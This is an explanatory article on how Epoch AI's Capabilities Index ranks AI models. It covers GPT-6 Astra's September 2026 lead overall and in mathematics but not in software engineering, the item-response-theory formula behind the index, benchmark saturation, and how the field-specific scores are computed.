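# GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index: first overall and in mathematics, behind in software engineering

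## What Epoch AI reported about GPT-6 Astra

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for an AI model's general capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in artificial intelligence, estimates it from the model's results on many tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166. Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had 164, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, had 162.

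Epoch also computes versions of the score for single fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, reports that Astra scored 170 on the Math-ECI, which uses only mathematics tests. No model had scored higher. On the SWE-ECI, the equivalent for software engineering, Astra scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

| Model | General ECI | Math-ECI | SWE-ECI |
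|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | | |

Lee gives no other headline figures. Since 170 is the record in mathematics, Fable 5.1 and Sol must both have scored below that, but their exact scores are among the table's empty cells.

Someone who used the overall score to choose a model for programming would have picked Astra, the weaker of the top two models on Epoch's software tests. Relying on the overall score can also mislead forecasters, because two models can rank in opposite orders in mathematics and software, and progress in the two fields supports different predictions.

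### The three models

All three are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, which can also write code and carry out long tasks with software tools. Of the top two, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out first, on 2 September 2026, together with a sister model called Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. OpenAI released Astra the next day, at first only to businesses. Paying ChatGPT subscribers were due to get access within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that the delay was meant to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities in their systems.

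Sol is older than Astra. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a federal safety review had already staggered the GPT-5.6 rollout by 2 August 2026. According to 李, Astra costs developers two and a half times as much as Sol, at $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write) of input and $50 per million of output.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the best model for software engineering to date." Lee's figures contradict that claim but agree with the post about mathematics. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that Epoch maintains, compared with 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for Sol.

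### Epoch AI and the date of the report

Epoch does more than test models. One edition of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, listed an estimate of how many AI agents the world's chips could run, a study of how fast the price of AI is falling, and trade data that pointed to chip smuggling through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026). Much of the institute's money has come from philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*, a secondary source, puts Epoch's 2025 funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at $4.1 million and its staff at 34.

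Lee's report is part of Data Insights, a series that Epoch AI describes as short investigations, each with one key graph and one takeaway. Epoch AI began publishing its shorter pieces weekly in 2025. Given this format, readers should not expect the Astra report to discuss causes at length. Lee also co-authored an October comparison that used the cybersecurity version of the index.

Epoch does not sell a competing model, which makes its rankings more useful than a developer's own. But it is not entirely independent of the developers. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Burnham, Epoch's head of benchmarks, in its passage on scientific discovery: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." Praise from a senior employee is a reason to examine Epoch's ranking more carefully when it favours the same model. Epoch later published a finding unfavourable to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the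 praise did not influence its results.

The report was most likely published between 3 September 2026, when Astra came out, and 18 September. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the dated list of the series, does not include it among the entries from 18 September to December. Later scores are also consistent with those dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October, Fable 5.1 stood at 166 and Astra shared first place with a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

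Fable 5.1's score had therefore risen two points in about six weeks, although the model had not changed. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so new results can change a model's score even if they are for other models. Epoch AI's index page, *Epoch Capabilities Index*, says that values "may shift slightly". This shift was as large as the lead Lee had reported. Astra's score must also have risen, since it was still ahead of Fable 5.1 in October, but anyone who quotes 166 against 164 should include the month.

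### Benchmarks and saturation

The index is based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. If two models are given the same tasks and scored by the same rule, the difference between their scores should reflect a difference between the models. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

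GPQA Diamond also illustrates saturation, where the best models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. In OpenAI's launch comparison, six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came second, less than a percentage point behind Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models have to complete tasks at a computer's command line, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1% and Astra scored 57.9%. The gap is wider there partly because the two benchmarks test different skills, but also because scores above 92% leave almost no room for a difference on GPQA Diamond.

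Benchmarks saturate because scores rise roughly along an S-shaped curve as models' general capability increases. Weak models get almost nothing right. In the middle of the curve, each gain in capability visibly raises the score, and near the top the scores level off. Only the middle part is of much use for ranking models. On a steep curve this part is short, so models pass through it quickly.

How quickly models exhaust a benchmark depends on how fast they improve, which the index can measure. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). For other models, the pace is 6 points a year. If a benchmark can distinguish models over a 14-point range of capability, the leading models will exhaust it in about a year. A benchmark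 with a range three times as wide would last about three years but measure less precisely, since each point of capability would change the score less.

On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system finds its way in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9%. The next best model in OpenAI's table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2%. The two models did not run under identical conditions, because OpenAI tested Astra with its own harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test) and changed two of its settings, saying this better matched real use. Even so, a single release took the benchmark from far from solved to having almost no room to measure further progress in the strongest model.

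A model can also score well because it is familiar with the test. Epoch acknowledges that developers can train models for particular benchmarks and that old test material can end up in training data. OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it and Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra's score fell to 39.0% and Sol's to 5.5%. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the drop may not be due to familiarity alone, but it shows that a perfect score is weak evidence of how a model will do on similar tasks outside the test.

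Some benchmarks are flawed from the start. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch began auditing benchmarks made by others. In late October, Mantell and Stewart announced verdicts on four more benchmarks, of which one passed and three were flawed. Another four had been published without enough information to judge them.

A single benchmark is therefore a poor guide to progress over several years. By the time a new model arrives, scores on the test that distinguished its predecessors may already be near the maximum, and scores on a replacement test cannot be compared with the old ones. Epoch combines many benchmarks, easy and hard, and links them through models that were tested on several. This can place a 2024 model and a 2026 model on the same scale even if few tests suit both.

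### How large the gaps are

That scale has no natural unit and no upper limit. Epoch set it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, so a score of 166 means little except in comparison with other scores. At the yearly pace of 14 points, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress, and its four-point lead over Sol equals about three and a half months. These conversions don't allow for error in the estimates.

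Astra's score of 166 is about what the existing trend would have given for the best model of September 2026. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out in September 2024 and has a score of about 137. Adding 14 points a year for two years gives 165. OpenAI presented Astra as "a new generation of intelligence", and it may be one in particular fields, but its general score was not a jump.

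The field scores use the same scale as the general score, so the numbers in the table are directly comparable. Astra's Math-ECI of 170 means that it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. Astra scored four points higher in mathematics than overall, and two points lower in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored three points higher in software engineering than overall.

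Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering are six points apart, which is three times its overall lead over Fable 5.1 and equal to about five months of progress at the frontier. For most practical purposes, this gap matters more than the overall rank, because on Epoch's figures a mathematician and a programmer would get rather different levels of ability from the same model.

Astra's first place depends on which benchmarks Epoch selects and how it weighs them. OpenAI's launch table includes another score from the same month that combines several benchmarks, the Intelligence Index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led that index with 65.7. Astra scored 61.2 and came fourth of the six models in the table, behind two other Anthropic models and barely ahead of Sol at 60.9.

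## 2025: how many benchmarks become one score

Epoch launched the index in 2025 because no single benchmark covers both weak and strong models. Testers also rarely run old models on new benchmarks, or new models on old ones, so models from different years often have no benchmark in common.

Early index data that Epoch AI published show the problem in mathematics. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American competition for strong secondary-school students. The last column covers the easier tiers of FrontierMath.

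| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | |
| o1-mini (high) | 137 | | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, shares no test with GPT-5, but GPT-4 connects them because it shares one test with each. The link is weak because GPT-4 scored 1% on one of those tests, which shows only that the test was far too hard for it. A comparison based on this link alone would be unreliable, but the index launched with nearly 40 benchmarks and many such links.

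Exam boards have the same problem when students take different exams, and they solve it with item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that this statistical method allows comparisons between students who took exams of different difficulty. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from the answers.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to AI models. Its main change was to treat a whole benchmark as a single question with a graded score. Many benchmarks don't publish results for each question, so using averages allowed the paper to include far more benchmarks. But a benchmark's weight then depends on how its makers divide it, and one split into two similar halves counts twice. FrontierMath, for instance, enters the index as two benchmarks, one for Tiers 1 to 3 and one for Tier 4.

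Three of the paper's five authors worked at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. Google sells models that compete with Astra and Fable, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product to which Epoch holds full rights.

### The formula

The whole method rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

- score(m, b) is the share of the available marks, between 0 and 1, that model m should get on benchmark b.
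- C_m is the model's capability. On Epoch's scale, this number is the ECI.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores half.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise around that point.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5.

A model's score on a benchmark depends only on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by the benchmark's slope. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model 3 points more capable scores σ(0.3), or about 57%. Near the ceiling, the same gain in score requires a much larger rise in capability. Going from 97% to 98% takes about 4 points, roughly ten times as many as going from 50% to 51%.

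Epoch's fitted slopes vary a good deal. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

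The same arithmetic applies to the two-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 in September 2026. If both models are near the middle of a benchmark's curve, the gap corresponds to about 4 percentage points on a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML and about 10 on one as steep as ARC-AGI. If both are close to the ceiling, their scores barely differ, and small chance variations in testing can hide the gap.

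*A benchmark is a sensor* estimates this loss of precision using Epoch's public code and two hypothetical scores on FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The exact margins are not very reliable, because the calculation assumes that scores scatter equally at every level, which is a poor approximation near the ceiling. But the margin should still widen there, because the curve flattens.

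### Fitting all the scores at once

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the roughly 6,800 that testing every model on every benchmark would have produced. From these scores they had to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard program then adjusted all the numbers together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, a method called least squares. The researchers also added a small penalty (strength 0.1) on large values, which discourages extreme estimates where there is little data. The program usually finishes within seconds.

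A simplified case shows how the fit can compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one are both known to have a slope of 0.1. Model P scores 80% on the easy one, and model R scores 60% on the hard one. Model Q scores 95% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. On the easy benchmark, the difference between 80% and 95% puts Q 15.6 points above P. On the hard benchmark, the difference between 30% and 60% puts R 12.5 points above Q. R is therefore about 28 points more capable than P. In the real data, the slopes are unknown as well, and different chains of models give conflicting answers, so the program searches for the values that best fit all the scores together.

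The equation doesn't determine the scale, so two numbers have to be chosen to fix it. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. In the paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

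The public index instead uses those two models as its anchors, at 130 and 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points. Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which also gives an interval for each score, but has kept the formula and the anchors.

The program received no release dates or figures for computing power, so the rise in capability over time comes from the scores alone. Among models that set a new record, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. To check whether this result depended on the choice of benchmarks, they repeated the fit 100 times with random subsets and got a median of 0.54 units a year.

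Their other results are less firm. They estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but estimates across three families of models ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold one. They found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. On simulated data with no acceleration, however, their detection method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

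### Which scores count

The index has grown since the paper. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on the developers' own reports for the other 14.

A benchmark qualifies only if its scores lie between 0 and 1. That excludes leaderboards such as WebDev Arena, which rate models by how often they beat one another. Before the fit, Epoch adjusts for guessing, so a model that answers four-option questions at random gets 0 instead of 25%. It also corrects for known faults in a test. The original FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% in Tier 4, so a raw score of 30% on that version of Tier 4 counts as 50%. If a model also has a score on the corrected version, Epoch uses only that score.

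Many models have several settings, such as more or less time to reason. Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark, whichever setting produced it. The ECI therefore measures a model's best performance, and someone who runs the same model on a cheaper setting should expect weaker results.

According to Epoch AI, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9, after the adjustments, to receive an ECI. This is stricter than the rule Ho and colleagues used, which required scores on at least four benchmarks. When they relaxed that minimum, more models came out with implausibly high or low capabilities. Under the current rule, a new model could do extremely well on most of its tests and still have no ECI until someone runs it on harder ones. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0 and 1.

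The index has no fixed list of weights. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that results on harder benchmarks provide more information about general capability, and that each benchmark's difficulty is estimated as part of the fit. A model can therefore top several leaderboards without topping the index, and one that excels in a single field but is ordinary elsewhere may get a low ECI.

### What the number does not mean

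The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. Astra, at 166, is not 11% more capable than GPT-5, at 150. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the paper's scale, and a different pair of anchors would have given it yet another score.

A score also does not show how a model compares with people. Replying to readers in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said that it had no human baseline and no score that would count as artificial general intelligence.

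Epoch considers the ECI scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, disputes this. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of the steps comes from an assumption about how scores are distributed, and argues that the logistic curve plays the same role in the ECI. A curve of a different shape would change the gaps between models even if the test results stayed the same.

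The paper contains evidence for this criticism. Ho and colleagues also tried a curve that rises in a straight line and stops abruptly at 0 and 100%. It fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 87% of the variation against 86%. On the straight line, going from 97% to 98% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 51%, whereas on the logistic curve it takes about ten times as much. The existing scores barely distinguish the two curves, and the choice matters most for the strongest models, which are near the ceiling on many tests. It affects the order of the models less. The essay concedes that another curve would leave the broad picture much the same, and finds a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks.

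One early attempt to give ECI points a practical meaning compared them with time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. In the paper, Ho and colleagues fitted time horizons to their capability estimates with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), and their equation implies a doubling about every 4.5 ECI points.

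Epoch described that 2025 comparison as approximate and tied it to the launch, so it may not hold for models 16 points above GPT-5. METR's results were not part of the index then, so the agreement was a real check of one measure against another. They are now among the 59 benchmarks, so any agreement today is partly due to that overlap.

### Selective reporting and training for the test

Developers choose which results to publish and have an incentive to leave out bad ones. If the index took its data from launch announcements, a developer could raise its model's score by withholding weak results. Epoch addresses this by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad.

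The list of benchmarks supports this reply, at least for new models. Epoch relies on developers' reports for 14 benchmarks, 13 of which date from 2022 or earlier. They include GSM8K and WinoGrande, which are easy for recent models. These benchmarks mainly help place older and weaker models in the index, so a developer would gain very little by withholding its new flagship's results on them.

Training towards the tests is harder to deal with, because a model that has practised on similar problems will do well no matter who runs the test. Epoch acknowledges this, and its index page says that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to do it more aggressively. That would raise those models' scores relative to closed ones, but it does not affect a comparison between Astra and Fable 5.1. The index includes ExploitBench, and Astra did much worse on OpenAI's newer version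 of that benchmark.

Ho and colleagues looked for both problems together. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a result on it. They compared nine optimized-for benchmarks with ten that no developer had reported, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. They then estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group. If developers were training for the tests they advertise, or publishing only their successes, models should look stronger on the optimized-for benchmarks.

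They did look stronger, by 0.12 units on average. To test whether chance could explain this, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random many times and measured the difference each time. Random divisions often produced gaps at least as large, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37, so the researchers reported no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a test with 19 benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect, and 0.12 units is about 3 ECI points, more than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1. An advantage shared by all models would raise every score equally and leave their order unchanged. The ranking would be distorted only if one developer trained for the tests more than another, and the average across all models cannot show that.

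### One dimension or several

The index gives each model one number, which makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. This is generally true. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how benchmarks rank the same models and finds a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields, only a little lower than the 0.79 within a field.

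Part of this agreement arises because the comparison includes models released years apart, and a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test. The agreement is weaker evidence about two flagships released in the same week, which may well be strong in different areas.

Ho and colleagues saw such differences in the errors of their fit. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. The predictions were still good overall, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

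Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, examines what a single score leaves out. Burnham used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. The largest component gave every major benchmark a positive weight and explained about half the variance. It represented general capability, much as the index measures it. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it did well at tasks such as operating a computer and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and GPT-5 scored lowest, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

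The split that Lee reported in 2026, with OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in software engineering, therefore seems to continue an older pattern. Burnham had limited evidence for that pattern at the time. He had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have blurred some differences between them.

Burnham also asked why one dimension explains so much. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything they do, or many separate abilities that rise together because developers pay to improve each of them. Both cases would produce similar benchmark scores. But a model with a higher ECI should also do better at work that no benchmark covers if the ability is general, and may not if developers improved each ability separately. Burnham took Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's investment in programming had not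 made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The meaning of a single score can also change as the tests change. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that if Epoch adds many difficult programming benchmarks, a model that is strong at programming will rise partly because the measure of general capability now includes more programming. The essay suggests, on evidence it describes as inconclusive, that this could explain the acceleration of 2024, when many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models.

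### A version with four axes

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human results to Epoch's framework to give the scores a real-world reference point. This made the limits of a one-dimensional scale more obvious. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty fits both people and models.

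In late August 2026 the lab therefore replaced each model's single capability with four abilities, and gave each benchmark four weights that set how much each ability counts. A model's expected score depends on the weighted sum of its abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty, passed through the same kind of S-curve as in the ECI. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The lab also added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts, and used a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability.

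The data alone could not determine so many numbers. Only 6% of the grid was filled, with about six scores per test-taker, and repeated runs of the program produced different sets of axes. The lab had to add two assumptions. The first was that experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. The second was that new releases in a model family are probably better than their predecessors, unless the data showed otherwise. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes.

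| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | No recent models tested |

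The human comparisons are the least reliable part. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average humans on fluid intelligence. The human scores on the agentic axis come from only a handful of measurements. The science result also reflects the kind of questions in the tests. Skilled people from other fields scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, worse than guessing, because its questions reward specialist knowledge across several sciences. A model that has learned the textbook material of every field has an advantage on such questions that it may not have in research.

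The case for more than one axis is stronger. When the lab held back individual scores and predicted them from the rest, four axes did far better than one, by about 1,000 units of log-probability (standard error 33). Some of that gain must come from the human test-takers, because a single axis cannot reproduce their pattern of strengths. If only AI models are compared, the advantage of four axes is probably smaller than this figure suggests.

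FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro are on different axes, so in this version too a model can lead in advanced mathematics and trail in software work. The lab finished its analysis days before Astra and Fable 5.1 came out, so its results include neither.

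## Spring 2026: separate scores for mathematics and software engineering

Epoch's own method for showing differences obscured by a single score is simpler than the four-axis version. It keeps the one scale but recalculates each model's position using only the results from one field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* documents the method behind the Math-ECI and the SWE-ECI. Epoch also offers an online tool that lets readers choose their own benchmarks. In May 2026, it used the field scores to describe the strengths and weaknesses of Anthropic's models.

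### How Epoch calculates a field score

An average of a model's mathematics results would depend too much on which tests it took. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, with 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. To compare such results, Epoch needs to know how hard each benchmark is, and the general index already provides that. The calculation of a Math-ECI has three steps:

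1. Epoch keeps each mathematics benchmark's difficulty and slope exactly as the general fit estimated them.
2. It drops the results on all other benchmarks.
3. It sets aside the model's general capability and searches for the capability that best matches the mathematics results alone.

The SWE-ECI works the same way with software engineering benchmarks. In both cases the search uses the logistic formula of the general index and least squares. For each model m, the program looks for the capability C_m that makes this sum as small as possible:

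Σ_b (σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]) − s_b)² + λC_m²

s_b is the model's actual score on benchmark b, and the sum runs over the benchmarks in the field. The last term is the small penalty on extreme values that Ho and colleagues also used. Epoch divides the penalty's strength of 0.1 by roughly the number of quantities in the fit, so with 264 models and 59 benchmarks λ would be about 0.0003. A penalty this weak matters only if the scores barely constrain C_m.

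Epoch kept the benchmark difficulties from the general fit, so a 170 in mathematics is comparable with a 166 overall. A new fit on the mathematics results alone would have produced its own difficulties and its own scale. Keeping the old difficulties also means that one model's new mathematics results can change another model's Math-ECI only by changing a benchmark's estimated difficulty or slope in the general fit.

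According to the documentation, Epoch also rescales the results to the same two anchors as the general index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If Epoch does this separately for each field, each of those two models has the same score in every field by definition, and all other models' field scores are partly relative to theirs.

The general ECI now comes from a Bayesian fit, while step 3 still uses the older least-squares method, so a small difference between a model's current Math-ECI and its general ECI may come from the difference in method. This probably did not affect the scores in the Astra report, because Barry and Lee published it on 16 September 2026 and Epoch announced the Bayesian version on 4 November. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, the staff page of the statistician who leads work on the index, gives both dates.

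### How Epoch draws the intervals

Under the current method, each field score has a 90% interval that reflects two kinds of uncertainty. The first arises because Epoch does not know the benchmarks' exact difficulties and slopes. The Bayesian fit produces about 1,000 posterior draws, each a complete set of plausible values. For example, FrontierMath might be slightly harder in one draw than in the next.

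The second concerns the choice of tests. For each posterior draw, Epoch creates ten bootstrap samples of the model's results in the field. Each sample has as many results as the original list and is drawn from it at random with replacement, so some results can appear more than once and others not at all. Epoch then estimates the model's capability for each of the 10,000 combinations of posterior draw and bootstrap sample. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those estimates.

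Suppose a model has only two mathematics results, one implying a capability of 168 and the other 172. A quarter of the bootstrap samples contain the first result twice and give 168. Another quarter contain the second twice and give 172, and the remaining half contain both and give about 170. The interval will be at least four points wide. If both results had implied 170, every sample would have given 170, and the interval's width would have come entirely from the posterior draws. Two benchmarks can agree by chance, so a narrow interval based on very few tests is somewhat suspect.

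### Which benchmarks belong to each field

All the benchmarks in the Math-ECI and the SWE-ECI are also part of the general index. Epoch AI's pages *Claude Opus 4.7* and *Claude Opus 4.5* sort results by field, which shows how Epoch classifies some of the benchmarks. The last column of the table lists other benchmarks in the index that probably belong to each field, judging by their subject or name.

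| Field | Classified by Epoch | Probably also included |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME | MATH Level 5, GSM8K, ProofBench |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified, MirrorCode | Aider Polyglot, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, GSO, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |

Epoch AI warns that developers have trained many models on mathematical material that may overlap with MATH Level 5, one of the easier mathematics tests. In software engineering, SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults that programmers reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

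Few models have results on every test in a field, so a field score is usually based on far fewer results than the general score. A model could get a Math-ECI from the two FrontierMath benchmarks alone, in which case the score would reflect only its performance on FrontierMath.

Epoch calculated its cybersecurity score, the Cyber ECI, differently because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. It first ran a separate joint fit with 34 additional cybersecurity benchmarks, then applied the three steps to the result. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, therefore have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI. The Cyber ECI can also lag behind updates to the general index, which the mathematics and software engineering scores use directly.

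### A worked example

The following model and benchmarks are invented. The numbers are chosen to give roughly Astra's three scores, and every slope is 0.1. For simplicity, each field has only one benchmark, although Epoch requires at least two.

The model scores 88.1% on the mathematics benchmark, which has a difficulty of 150. The logistic function gives 0.881 when its input is 2. With a slope of 0.1, this puts the model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty, so its mathematics score is 170. The model scores 71.1% on the software benchmark, which has a difficulty of 155. That corresponds to an input of 0.9, or 9 points above the difficulty, so its software score is 164.

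If a single capability has to account for both results, no value can match both exactly, so the program looks for the one with the smallest total error. The table shows four candidate values and the scores each predicts.

| Capability | Mathematics (actual 88.1%) | Software (actual 71.1%) | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 80.2% | 71.1% | 62 |
| 165.9 | 83.1% | 74.8% | 39 |
| 167 | 84.6% | 76.9% | 46 |
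| 170 | 88.1% | 81.8% | 114 |

The best value is about 165.9, more than a point below the midpoint of 167. The mathematics benchmark has less influence on the estimate because the model's score is closer to the maximum there. One point of capability changes the predicted result by about 1 percentage point around a score of 88%, and by about 2 around 71%. Moving the estimate a point away from 164 therefore adds about twice as much error in software as moving it a point away from 170 adds in mathematics.

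A model whose best field is nearly saturated will thus tend to get a general score closer to its weaker fields. The example shows that scores of 170, 164 and 166 for one model can be consistent. It does not explain Astra's actual 166, which came from many more benchmarks than the two in the example, including some outside both fields.

### What a field score means

If a model's mathematics results match a general ECI of 170 but its actual general ECI is 166, it must do less well on other benchmarks. The four-point gap understates the difference, because the general score includes the mathematics results. Without them, the score would be below 166.

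The scores cannot show whether AI is progressing faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because the general fit has already accounted for any difference in pace. A chart of the best Math-ECI over time is easy to mistake for a chart of progress in mathematics.

In another invented case, model B is 10 points more capable than model A on the general scale. A scores 20% on a mathematics test and 40% on a software test, while B scores 80% and 60%. The general fit accounts for the larger gain in mathematics by giving that test a slope of about 0.28, compared with about 0.08 for the software test. When Epoch later estimates capability from each test alone, these slopes convert both the 60-percentage-point gain in mathematics and the 20-percentage-point gain in software into 10 points of capability, the same increase as on the general scale.

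The separate scores can still show departures from the general pattern. If a new model does much better in mathematics than its results elsewhere would suggest, its Math-ECI will jump above its general ECI. A developer's models can also move from below their general score in a field to above it over several generations. Astra's record therefore shows how it compares with other models, but it does not show whether AI models as a whole are improving faster in mathematics than in programming.

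The scores also do not measure how difficult tasks are for people. A task that most people find trivial can rank as highly difficult on Epoch's scale if models fail at it. A model that scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering is therefore not necessarily closer in ability to the best mathematicians than to the best programmers.

The division into fields was also chosen in advance. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, let the test results determine its four axes, and none of them was specific to mathematics. This is weak evidence because the data are sparse, but it is a reason to treat the Math-ECI as a summary of results on mathematics tests and not to assume that it measures a distinct mathematical ability.

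### When a model gets a field score

Through November 2026, Epoch AI gave a model a field score if it had results on at least two benchmarks in the field. By 5 December, Epoch AI had tightened this rule, and a model now needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks, after the adjustments for guessing and faulty questions.

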